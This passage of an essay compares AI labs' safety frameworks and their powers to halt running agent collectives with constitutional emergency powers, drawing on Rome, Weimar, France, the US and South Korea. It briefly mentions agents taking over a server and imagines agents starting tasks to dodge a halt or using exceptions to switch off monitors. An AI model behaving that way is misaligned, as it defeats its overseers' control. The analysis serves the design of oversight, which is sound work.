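| OpenAI | Further development at the "Critical" level of capability, until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar ones |

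OpenAI can use its exception only if it judges that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and remains more protective than the rival. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The Hugging Face attack fell far below that level, so a collective can do serious damage without causing the harm the framework is designed to prevent.

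OpenAI divides authority over these decisions somewhat as California's refineries do, except that the operator in charge of a refinery unit can order a shutdown. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, assesses the risks and makes recommendations to company leaders who are also responsible for commercial success. A board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI can also decide what a halt means. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, while other work on the model continued in isolated environments. This may have been sensible, since OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra had reached that level, but the company itself decided which work was safe enough to continue.

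Anthropic's promise to pause was firmer in 2023 than it is now. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

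Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, companies will probably need internal controls that stop even their chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff use models. This would be a strong safeguard, but Anthropic does not promise to adopt it unless others do.

People disagree about how binding the old promise was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author had pushed for the change, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. It accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic responding to the piece said that Anthropic employees had, on more than a dozen occasions, explicitly described the policy as binding. Both accounts could be true, since employees may have sincerely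 believed in a commitment that the company was free to rewrite. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in the first seven months or so of 2026.

### The case for trusting companies, and the conflict of interest

Anthropic says it loosened its commitment because risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a serious argument against a long pause by a single company, especially if its rivals would quickly overtake it.

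The argument is much weaker for halting a running collective. A company that stopped one test for an hour every day would lose only about 4% of that test's running time. Competition therefore does not justify leaving running systems out of the frameworks. A simpler explanation is that the companies wrote the frameworks mainly for decisions about development and release, at a time when damage by agents during internal tests seemed a more distant risk.

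Exceptions based on competitors also risk weakening safeguards across companies. If one company lowers its safeguards because a rival has done so, a third can cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's condition that it must remain more protective than the rival slows this decline but does not prevent it, because the rival can lower its safeguards again. Anthropic concludes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

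Companies sometimes stop their own work even when doing so sets them back considerably, which suggests that they do not always put speed first. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also paused access to a model after noticing unwanted behaviour during limited internal use, and restored access after strengthening the safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic undid part of a model's training in February 2026 and froze some of its training environments in April.

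But companies also have the most reason to publicise these decisions. Outsiders rarely hear about it when staff consider a halt and decide against it. OpenAI disclosed its 27 June decision two months later, in a report on a much larger incident, and Anthropic did not disclose its February and April interruptions until the end of August. Even basic information is scarce for less prominent developers. Perez cites a review of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had no published results from internal safety tests.

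A company's interests can sway the people who decide whether to halt its agents, even when those people act in good faith. A manager who must choose between a certain delay and an uncertain danger can honestly conclude that the danger is small, and the company that pays the manager also writes the rules for the decision. An operator who stops a collective unnecessarily must explain the interruption right away, while one who lets it run usually has nothing to explain because no harm follows, just as most pilots who continue an unstable approach land safely.

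## How constitutions divide emergency power

Governments face a similar conflict of interest in a crisis. Someone has to be able to act at once, but whoever gets that power may want to keep it afterwards. Most constitutions deal with this through a state of emergency, which gives a government powers it does not normally have, such as the power to detain suspects without charge.

A constitution can decide separately who declares a state of emergency, who exercises the extra powers, what stays forbidden while it lasts, and who ends it. The table shows how four systems made these choices.

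| System | Who declares | Who exercises the powers | What stays forbidden | Who ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Republic | The consuls, at the Senate's suggestion | A dictator they name | Offensive wars, judging civil cases | The dictator, within six months |
| Germany, Article 48 (1919) | The president | The president and ministers | Suspending rights outside a list of seven | The president, or parliament by demanding it |
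| France, Article 16 (1958) | The president | The president | Very little, apart from dissolving the National Assembly | The president |
| United States, National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president | The president | Using powers that no law grants | The president, or Congress if it can survive a veto |

### The consul who could not choose himself

The Roman Republic split its executive power between two consuls, who served for a year and could veto each other. This guarded against a new king but could leave Rome without a decision in wartime. The Senate could then propose that the consuls name a dictator, whose orders no other official could veto. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman explains in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that the consuls sometimes chose the dictator together and sometimes drew lots to decide which of them would choose, but that the consul who chose could never name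 himself.

This rule worked against capture, because a consul who exaggerated a danger would only hand power to somebody else. The dictator served for at most six months, could not renew the term, and depended on the Senate for money. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom overstayed. The office also reduced delay, since one commander could act without a colleague's consent. Rome had 12 dictatorships between 218 and 203 BC, when Hannibal's army was in Italy.

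The early record is less certain than these figures suggest, because accounts of the first dictators mix history with legend, as Van den Berge notes in *Roman Dictatorship*. Drawing on the legal historian Marc de Wilde, he also argues that informal restraints controlled the dictators more than formal law did. That would help explain why the limits failed once a general with an army decided to ignore them.

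After 202 BC, Rome's wars moved abroad and the dictatorship fell out of use for 120 years. In 82 BC, Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war, had himself appointed dictator without the six-month limit, and used the office to kill his personal enemies. Julius Caesar had himself appointed four times, finally as "dictator for all time". Both men broke the two rules that had kept the office safe, which barred a dictator from choosing himself and fixed the length of his term. Machiavelli blamed their ambition and the loyalty of their armies rather than the office. His argument is a fair defence of the earlier dictatorship, but it means that the rules had worked only while nobody was strong enough to break them.

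### How Article 48 failed

The constitution of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, gave emergency power to an elected president. If public order was seriously disturbed or endangered, Article 48 let the president use the army, issue decrees and suspend seven basic rights. The president had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, of any such measure immediately and revoke it if the Reichstag demanded.

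A simple majority of the Reichstag could end an emergency measure at any time. But the president could weaken this check by dissolving the Reichstag under another article, and the election for a new one could be up to 60 days away.

In July 1930, the Reichstag rejected part of Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's budget plan, and President Paul von Hindenburg imposed the plan by decree. The Reichstag voted to revoke the decree. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, and the government issued a revised version of the decree before the election. In that election, the Nazi Party went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats then tolerated Brüning's decrees, partly because they feared the result of another election. In 1932, the Reichstag passed five laws, while the president issued dozens of emergency decrees.

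In September 1932, the Reichstag was about to revoke another decree, and Hindenburg dissolved it, citing that danger. The deputies still voted against the government, 512 to 42, but the government treated the vote as void because the Reichstag no longer legally existed.

Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933 and dissolved the Reichstag again two days later, so no parliament was sitting when the Reichstag building burned on 27 February. The next day, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that indefinitely suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, along with protection against arbitrary arrest. The government used the decree to arrest Communists and Social Democrats, and it stayed in force until 1945. In March, the newly elected Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act needed a two-thirds majority.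 By the time of the vote, the Communist deputies were in custody or in hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber.

Article 48 was only one cause of this collapse. From July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in the Reichstag, so no democratic majority could have governed. But the constitution also had two design weaknesses. The president could dissolve the Reichstag, which was supposed to be able to end his emergency powers, whenever it was about to do so. And a two-thirds rule gives little protection if the government can arrest the people who would vote no.

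Some later constitutions closed the first gap. France, Hungary, Poland and Romania all adopted rules against dissolving parliament during an emergency.

### A president who judges when the danger is over

Article 16 of the French constitution allows emergency powers only when a serious and immediate threat to the country's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments has interrupted the normal working of government. But the president decides whether these conditions hold, and for how long. The president must consult the Constitutional Council, France's constitutional court, but can ignore its published opinion. Parliament stays in session throughout but cannot end the emergency.

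This design lets a president act very quickly. President Charles de Gaulle used it in April 1961, when generals in Algeria rebelled. The rebellion collapsed within days, yet de Gaulle kept the powers until the end of September. Ackerman thinks de Gaulle was right to invoke Article 16 but sees ample room for abuse in a text that lets the president decide when to give up the powers. An official who benefits from an emergency can always find some remaining danger, much as an agent can find one last task to complete before it obeys a halt.

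France amended the article in 2008. After 30 days, the leader of either house of parliament, or 60 members of one house, can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions still hold. After 60 days, the council must examine the question without being asked. Its opinions are public but still do not bind the president.

Emergency powers can persist even when parliament decides whether to extend them. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared an emergency under an ordinary law of 1955 instead of Article 16 of its constitution. The emergency was meant to last 12 days, but Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* describes how extensions kept it going for two years, until parliament made several of the measures permanent, including warrantless restrictions on people's movements. Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948, and its parliament can renew it each year by a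 simple majority. Johnson concludes that constitutions regulate how an emergency starts much more carefully than how it ends.

### How Congress lost its vote

The US Constitution contains little about emergencies, so most of the president's emergency powers come from ordinary laws. By the 1970s, Congress had passed about 470 such laws. A Senate committee found that four emergencies declared since 1933 were still in force. President Truman had declared one of them during the Korean War, and a later administration had used it to support an embargo on Cuba.

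The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended existing emergencies and set rules for new ones. The president could still declare an emergency alone but had to specify which legal powers he was using and report to Congress. An emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Most importantly, Congress could end one by a majority vote of both houses, without the president's signature.

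This last safeguard lasted only seven years. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule the executive with a vote that bypasses the president's signature. In 1985, Congress therefore changed the Act so that it needs a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president with the support of 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency going.

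In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border after Congress refused to provide all the wall funding he wanted. Weitzman (2021) cites polls in which most Americans disapproved, including one where 37% approved and 55% did not. Both houses voted to end the emergency, which would have been enough under the 1976 rules, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds, so the emergency continued.

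Congress can still end an emergency when the president agrees, as in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency. The check is weakest against a president who wants to keep the powers and can veto the resolution. Even if Congress overrides the veto, the president could declare a new emergency the next day.

The Act's other safeguards have also been weak. Each house "shall meet" every six months to consider whether an emergency should end, but Ackerman found in 2004 that neither house had ever done so and that courts offered no remedy. Yearly renewal had also become routine. In November 2001, the president renewed an emergency concerning Iran that was already 22 years old. An expiry date does little to prevent self-exemption if the person who holds the power can postpone that date with a notice.

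### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman proposed a system in which an emergency ends unless parliament keeps voting to extend it, by a larger majority each time. He designed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for terrorist attacks that cause panic without threatening the survival of the state. The table shows how many votes against an extension would end the emergency at each stage, in a parliament of 100 members who all vote.

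| Stage | Support needed to continue | Votes against that end it |
|---|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not in session | None; the executive acts alone | – |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 21 |

The first stage avoids delay by letting the government act within hours of an attack. The later stages guard against capture, because a governing party with 55 seats could prolong the emergency alone for the first few months but would then need votes from its opponents. Ackerman expects a government that knows this to use its powers more carefully from the start.

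The same steps apply in reverse once an emergency has ended, so a president could not simply declare a new one the next day. If the emergency ended at the 80% stage, declaring a new one would take 80% at first, then 70% two months later, and so on down.

South Africa already has a simpler version. Its parliament can approve an emergency for 21 days and extend it once for up to three months by a simple majority, but every later extension needs 60%. Ackerman calls this a breakthrough but points out that the required majority rises only once. The African National Congress won 266 of 400 seats (66.5%) in the 1999 election, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party's help, which a further step to 80% would have prevented.

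Poland relies on a fixed limit instead. Its president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and parliament can extend it only once, by 60 days. Ackerman thinks this is too rigid, because if the danger lasts longer than 150 days, the government must either give up powers it may need or break the law. Requiring a larger majority for each extension lets a long emergency continue as long as nearly everyone agrees that the danger is real.

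Under the German constitution of 1949, a "state of defence", which covers armed attacks, needs a two-thirds majority to begin and continues until both houses vote to end it. Johnson praises Germany for giving the legislature control over how emergencies end. Ackerman is more critical, because the emergency continues if the legislature doesn't act, whereas under Ackerman's plan inaction would end it.

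### Giving the opposition the evidence

A vote is a weak check if the government controls what the voters know. Ackerman argues that rising majorities would even give a government more reason to hide its mistakes, since it would need support from people outside its own party. He therefore puts the committees that oversee the emergency under opposition control:

1. Opposition parties hold most of the seats on each committee. They nominate three candidates for the chair, and the governing party picks one of them.
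2. The government must give the committees immediate access to all documents, and the committees decide how much to publish.
3. Before each vote on an extension, the committees report to the whole legislature, in secret if necessary.
4. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority publishes a report within a year.

In the United States, the party that does not hold the presidency would run these committees, even if it controlled Congress. These rules address self-exemption by preventing the people whose conduct is in question from controlling the evidence.

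Throughout the emergency, the government could not torture detainees, censor political speech or change the basic laws on the legislature, the courts and the executive. It could detain suspects without the usual evidence, but only for 45 to 60 days. It would have to compensate innocent detainees from the security services' budget, which would give those services a reason to release people they had arrested by mistake.

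Ackerman would let the government declare an emergency only after an actual attack. Security services always report serious threats, and their reports are secret, so outsiders could not check a claim that an attack was imminent, but everyone can see that one has taken place. This makes the trigger hard to manipulate, but it also means the government cannot use emergency powers to prevent the first attack.

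### Tribe and Gudridge's objections

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, the constitutional scholars Tribe and Gudridge (2004) argue that this drawback is too great. If extra powers of surveillance or detention can prevent an attack, they say, a government needs them more on 10 September than on 12 September. In their view, much of the useful work against terrorism is routine, such as sharing information between agencies, and calls for narrow, lasting powers rather than the broad, short-term ones in Ackerman's plan.

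They also doubt that politicians would resist using the label. Suppose terrorists kill a dozen people in a shopping mall. A politician who said this was not an emergency would seem to be telling the victims' families that their loss did not matter enough. If attacks came every five years and each led to six months of emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under emergency rule.

Another objection is that repeated votes might pull hesitant legislators into the majority. Research on group decisions suggests that people who broadly agree often become more extreme as they discuss a question, and that doubters keep quiet when they see a large majority against them. In *This Is Not a War* (2004), Ackerman replied that such findings apply better to juries than to legislatures. Tribe and Gudridge concede that they are describing a possibility rather than a likely outcome.

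American voting records give some support to both sides. In October 2001, about six weeks after the attacks, the House of Representatives passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, by 357 votes to 66. That 84% majority would have cleared even Ackerman's highest threshold, so his plan depends on fear fading over the following months. He thinks it would, and points out that 115 members of that House sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80% of the issues it scored, more than the 88 votes needed to end an emergency at the final stage. But those members might still vote differently on an emergency.

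Tribe and Gudridge's strongest objection is that emergency measures rarely stay confined to the emergency. After September 2001, a law library in Illinois cited the attacks to defend its demand for identification, and a prosecutor in California mentioned them in a gang member's assault trial. The PATRIOT Act was an ordinary law, so a vote to end an emergency would not have affected it. France likewise turned emergency measures into permanent law in 2017. Requiring rising majorities to extend an emergency limits how long it formally lasts, but a legislature can still grant similar powers by a simple majority.

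A public timetable might also help attackers, who would know when the extra powers would expire. If another attack followed each emergency, people might conclude that the previous rules had been too weak and remove more protections every time.

Tribe and Gudridge would keep ordinary constitutional law in force during a crisis, with courts developing its limits case by case and Congress restraining the president. Ackerman replies that judges tend to defer to the government when the danger seems greatest. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from part of the country. Congress compensated surviving internees only in 1988, with $20,000 each. Courts may eventually correct a mistake, but a correction 44 years later doesn't help people while they are detained.

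### Breaking the law and admitting it

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, doubts that any legal design can keep an emergency separate from normal life. He argues that if a constitution makes no allowance for crises, officials will break it and pretend otherwise, but if it does, the exceptions will spread into ordinary law. He proposes leaving the law unchanged and accepting that officials may sometimes have to break it.

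Under this model, an official who believes that only an illegal act can protect the public may commit it but must openly admit it. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve the act or hold the official to account, which can include legal penalties. The official has to act without knowing what the public will decide, and Gross expects this uncertainty to discourage all but the most necessary violations.

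Abraham Lincoln came close to this at the start of the American Civil War. He suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, without waiting for Congress. He then defended this publicly and said he trusted Congress to ratify it. Congress passed a law authorising suspension almost two years later, in 1863. Lincoln also argued that the Constitution might allow what he did, so the case only partly fits the model.

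Gross's proposal causes almost no delay, because the official needs nobody's permission. Unlike the other designs, it accepts that officials will sometimes exempt themselves from a rule but does not let them decide whether they were right. Its weakness is that it relies on candour from the person with the most to hide. Lincoln could hardly have kept his suspension secret, but the public might never learn of a secret detention programme and so never judge it. Ackerman worries most that officials who may break the law openly would have a reason to whip up fear, since a frightened public is more likely to approve.

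### Who decides on the exception

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, drew a much more radical conclusion from the limits of law. In 1922 he wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "the exception" to mean a crisis in which the state sets aside its own legal order. No law can describe every such crisis in advance, so somebody has to judge when one has arrived. Schmitt thought that whoever makes that judgement holds the real power in the state, whatever its constitution provides. If he is right, a constitution can only appear to divide emergency power among several holders.

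Schmitt is right that somebody has to judge, but one person need not make every judgement. A Roman consul could decide that a crisis required a dictator but could not become that dictator. Under Ackerman's plan, the president decides for a week or two, a majority of the legislature decides for the next few months, and a minority can then end the emergency. The law can divide decisions this way without defining every possible danger, as long as it settles who decides next and what happens if they do not agree.

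Schmitt's challenge is harder to answer when the holder of emergency power refuses to give it up. Ackerman imagines a president who loses a vote because only 75% of the legislature supports an extension that needs 80%, then declares that the emergency continues. The courts could show that this was illegal simply by comparing the two numbers. Ackerman would also require judges to start hearing detainees' cases as soon as the emergency legally ended, so that officials across the country would have to choose between obeying the president and obeying the law. Some might hand over their prisoners, and the public might rally behind them, though Ackerman admits that it might not.

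## How often emergency powers are abused, and what carries over to AI

Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and judged that governments had violated their own constitutions in 115 of them, or 13%. They counted a violation if the government ignored the constitution's procedure for declaring an emergency, exceeded its permitted powers during the emergency, or extended it past the constitutional limit.

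Emergencies that followed political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those that followed natural disasters, and autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. Among the 97 emergencies that governments declared in response to domestic events, those declared during recessions or under constitutions that listed many permitted grounds were also more likely to be unlawful.

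Surprisingly, unlawful declarations were also more likely in countries whose parliaments have two chambers, although a second chamber ought to be an extra check. In the published abstract, Bjørnskov and colleagues tie the result to constitutions that require the second chamber to approve the declaration, and part of the explanation may lie in how they define unlawfulness. Suppose two governments each declare an emergency with the support of the first chamber only. This is lawful in a country that requires nothing more, but unlawful in one that also requires the second chamber's consent, so only one government is counted even though both did the same thing. The summary of a later version, *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2024), no longer mentions the result, so the finding is poor evidence against having a second approver.

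For the same reason, 13% is the rate of rule-breaking, not of abuse. President de Gaulle, for example, kept his emergency powers for months after the rebellion in Algeria had collapsed, but Article 16 left that decision to him.

The COVID-19 pandemic reversed one of these findings. By May 2020, 99 governments had states of emergency in force. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were now substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger. Strict rules that are easy to break may again be part of the reason. But in both studies, constitutions that gave governments more room also had more unlawful emergencies. The definition can't explain that, because loose rules are harder to break. Giving a government generous emergency powers does not seem to keep it within the law.

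### A score for emergency powers

*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) builds a six-part index to compare constitutions. The first three parts measure how easily a government can declare an emergency, and the last three measure how much it gains by doing so.

| Part of the index | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | The legislature or a court | The head of government or the cabinet |
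| Who approves | The legislature or a court | Nobody |
| Permitted grounds | Only war and natural disasters | "Internal security" or "general danger" |
| Dissolving parliament | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Suspending rights | No rights | All rights |
| Censorship and seizing property | Neither | Both, with no duty to compensate owners |

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the index is their average:

index = (declaration + approval + grounds + dissolution + rights + censorship and seizure) / 6.

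An imagined constitution lets the head of government declare an emergency on grounds of "general danger", but only with parliament's approval. The government can then suspend some rights, but it cannot dissolve parliament, censor the press or seize property. The six scores are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0.67 and 0, which give an index of 0.44. The constitution scores 0.67 for ease of declaring an emergency and 0.22 for the benefits, so an emergency is fairly easy to declare and offers the government limited benefit.

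The average index rose from 0.23 in 1950 to almost 0.35 in 2011. Ghana's first constitution after independence scored 0.14 in 1957, and its 1969 constitution scored 0.51. Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71. The share of emergency constitutions that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59% in 1950 to 81% in 2017, but the share that require someone else's approval also rose, from 44% to 56%. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31.

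The index covers only constitutional text, so it misses ordinary laws such as the US National Emergencies Act. It gives all six parts equal weight because no accepted theory ranks them.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments declare fewer emergencies after natural disasters when doing so is harder, but found no such effect for political turmoil. A demanding procedure therefore seems to deter the emergencies that are least likely to be unlawful, and to make little difference to the more dangerous kind. Having no procedure is not a solution either, because countries without emergency provisions declared emergencies more often than countries with them.

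### More powers and more deaths

In 1930, a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic shortly after Rafael Trujillo became president. Trujillo used it to justify seizing bank accounts, levying emergency taxes and imposing martial law, and he went on to rule for decades. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, tested whether this was typical. They chose natural disasters because governments cannot provoke them the way they can provoke riots.

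Their data covered up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Each observation was one country in one year in which a disaster had affected at least one in every thousand inhabitants. In simplified form, they estimated

ln(deaths) = a + b × ln(people affected) + c × ease + d × benefits + other factors.

The other factors included population, income, the form of government and the previous year's deaths. Controlling for the number of people affected makes it possible to compare disasters of similar size. If emergency powers help governments save lives, d should be negative, because a government that can requisition boats and enter private land should rescue more people.

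More people died where the constitution gave the executive more benefits, and the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the link. The ease of declaring an emergency had no clear effect on deaths overall, but it was associated with worse human rights, especially after serious disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt are inconsistent on civil conflict, linking easy declaration to fewer conflicts in their results but to more intense ones in their conclusion.

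Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Broad powers might also get in the way of private relief efforts. But if using the extra powers caused deaths, the link between benefits and deaths should be stronger in years when a government had them, and it was about the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency. The estimates for years with a declared emergency were imprecise, so there may be a difference that they didn't detect. Another possible explanation is that badly run states tend both to write permissive constitutions and to handle disasters badly. Bjørnskov and Voigt could rule out the simpler explanation that countries with more disasters give their governments more power, because the two were almost unrelated.

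### Crises do damage of their own

Earlier studies had mixed results. Davenport (1996) found that governments whose constitutions mention emergencies or martial law were less willing to use repression. Keith and Poe (2004) found that tighter constraints on the executive during an emergency were associated with more human rights abuses. These findings don't strictly contradict each other, since Davenport studied whether a constitution has emergency provisions and Keith and Poe studied how strict they are. Both could hold if past abuse leads countries to write stricter rules, rather than stricter rules leading to abuse.

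Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the chance of erosion in an ordinary year were 4%, it would be 7% in an emergency year. But a coup attempt can both damage a democracy and lead to a state of emergency, so the 75% includes harm that would have occurred without the emergency declaration.

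In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compares types of crisis in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democracy declined after emergencies with a domestic, man-made cause but not after those declared for natural disasters. So a state of emergency does not by itself seem to weaken an established democracy. Either governments misuse the powers mainly when they face political opponents, or the turmoil itself causes most of the decline.

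Peltz also found abuse less likely in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to oversee and investigate the government. This supports Ackerman's proposal to give opposition parties control of the oversight committees, although countries with strong oppositions probably differ in many other ways.

The best-supported pattern is that emergency powers are associated with worse outcomes when they offer more to the person who holds them. More permissive provisions were associated with more unlawful emergencies, and larger benefits with more deaths. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024) reports that countries took longer to return to normal when the executive had more to gain. These results use overlapping data and come largely from the same two researchers, so they are not independent confirmations.

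### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

A separate body can end an emergency almost at once, as a recent case in South Korea shows. At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Opposition parties controlled the National Assembly and had been fighting him over the budget and investigations into his wife. The constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members of the Assembly demand it.

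Heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the Assembly, but enough members broke through to hold a vote. At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to end martial law, well over the 151 needed. Yoon lifted it at about 4:30. The Assembly took roughly two and a half hours to reach its decision, and the government took another three and a half to carry it out.

Yoon had to let the cabinet deliberate before declaring martial law, but this check failed. According to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), Yoon called 11 cabinet members to the president's office, and several testified that he simply informed them of the decision. The Seoul High Court found that he had failed to call nine others or had notified them too late. Cabinet members are a weak check when they owe their jobs to the president and have only minutes to object.

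The Assembly had two advantages over the German Reichstag of 1930. South Korea's president has no power to dissolve it, and its vote did not need the president's consent. But it still had to get 151 members into one building, and if the blockade had held, their legal right to end martial law would have been of little use that night.

Removing Yoon took much longer. The first attempt to impeach him, on 7 December, failed because his party boycotted the vote and only 195 members took part, five short of the two-thirds required. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, which suspended his powers. Presidential guards blocked an attempt to arrest him on 3 January 2025, but police arrested him on 15 January. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April by eight votes to none.

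Criminal courts have since sentenced Yoon several times. In February 2026, he was sentenced to life in prison for insurrection, which he appealed. In July, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for bypassing the cabinet, falsifying the official proclamation and using guards to resist arrest.

Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reports the most recent ruling. On 4 December 2026, an appeal court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, reduced from 30, for ordering secret drone flights over Pyongyang about two months before martial law. Prosecutors said that Yoon had wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. Under Ackerman's rule, a leader may declare an emergency only after an actual attack. This stops leaders from inventing an attack, but it gives those who want emergency powers a reason to provoke one.

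### How a halt differs from an emergency

Emergency powers expand what a government may do, while a halt mostly stops activity. For example, someone who halts a collective that pays invoices does not gain the power to pay them.

Unnecessary halts therefore do different damage from unnecessary states of emergency, which can put innocent people in prison. A halt does harm by interrupting a service. That may only leave bills unpaid until the agents resume, but it is much more serious if the agents are dispatching ambulances. In either case, the harm usually stops growing when the service returns.

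The incentives also differ, since a president may gain a great deal by declaring an emergency, while a company usually loses money by halting its own agents. The 13% rate of unlawful emergencies therefore can't be used to estimate how often companies would misuse a halt. A collective's operator is more likely to fail to halt it than to misuse a halt, and nothing stopped the system in most of the incidents Perez studied.

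An outsider could still abuse the power to halt a collective. A government could stop the agents that run an opposition party's campaign, or a platform could stop a competitor's agents over a flimsy alarm. Threatening a halt might be enough to win concessions. The risk of abuse is greater if the same office may also read the collective's data or give its agents new instructions, because a halt would then give the office new powers, as declaring an emergency does for a government. If larger benefits encourage abuse, an office that can only stop a collective is safer than one that can also take it over.

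### The exception that keeps a collective running

Claiming an exception to a halt may be the closest counterpart to declaring an emergency. An agent might request an exception to finish a transfer, or a company might argue that its agents have to keep working because a rival's agents are still running. Both cite special circumstances to justify something the halt forbids, and both benefit if the exception is granted.

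Bjørnskov and Voigt's index can be adapted to test such exceptions.

| Part of the index | Question about an exception to a halt | A strict answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares | Who may claim that work must continue? | Named staff, for one named task |
| Who approves | Who has to agree? | Someone who gains nothing from the work |
| Permitted grounds | Which reasons count? | A short list, such as keeping a reactor's cooling pumps on |
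| Dissolving parliament | Can the claimant switch off the monitor or remove the overseer? | No |
| Suspending rights | Which safeguards lapse in the meantime? | Only those that would prevent the named task |
| Censorship and seizing property | Can the claimant withhold logs or take more computing power? | No |

The same test can be applied to the exception in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lets the company loosen its safeguards to match a less careful rival, although this exception doesn't concern halts. It does badly on the first two questions, because OpenAI both claims that the exception applies and approves that claim. It does better on grounds, because only a rival's release can justify using it.

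Nobody has tested whether strict answers make exceptions rarer in AI companies. If the evidence from constitutions applies to AI, the last three questions deserve at least as much attention as the first three. Constitutional rules about declaring an emergency did little to reduce emergencies after turmoil, while the benefits of declaring one were linked to several kinds of harm. A payment agent would gain little from abusing an exception that lets it finish one transfer under full monitoring, but an agent with something to hide could gain a lot if the exception also turned off the monitor.

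### Which constitutional lessons carry over

Whoever judges that the special circumstances exist should not benefit from the judgement. Rome applied this rule when it barred a consul from choosing himself as dictator. In decisions about exceptions to a halt, the rule excludes managers whose bonuses depend on the collective's output and agents with unfinished tasks. In decisions about the halt itself, it also excludes competitors. The drawback is that the people who run a collective usually know the most about it. They can supply evidence and argue their case, but somebody else should decide.

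The judge should also ask how the special circumstances arose. In a simple parallel to the drone case, an agent that knows a halt is coming could start a large transfer a minute earlier, then cite the unfinished transfer as its reason to continue. A rule to disregard any task begun after the first alarm would remove most of the incentive to do this.

The party that holds an exception must not control whether it is revoked. A US president can veto a resolution to end an emergency, and a company could similarly block the end of an exception if its own managers had to agree. The outsider who withdraws an exception also needs a way to enforce the decision. South Korea's lawmakers had the legal right to end martial law but had to get past soldiers to use it. Agents that have taken over a server, as some did at OpenAI in July 2026, could easily block an order that has to pass through it.

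Other constitutional safeguards would do harm if designers copied them directly. Requiring broad agreement before an emergency begins protects citizens, but requiring it before a halt causes delay and makes a missed halt more likely, as in the earlier example of 11 agents voting independently. Broad agreement is better suited to exceptions, where a delay keeps the agents stopped. A short list of permitted grounds also makes sense for exceptions, but a halt limited to listed dangers would miss the ones nobody foresaw. An emergency is safer if it expires by default, whereas a halt that did so would switch a faulty collective back on.

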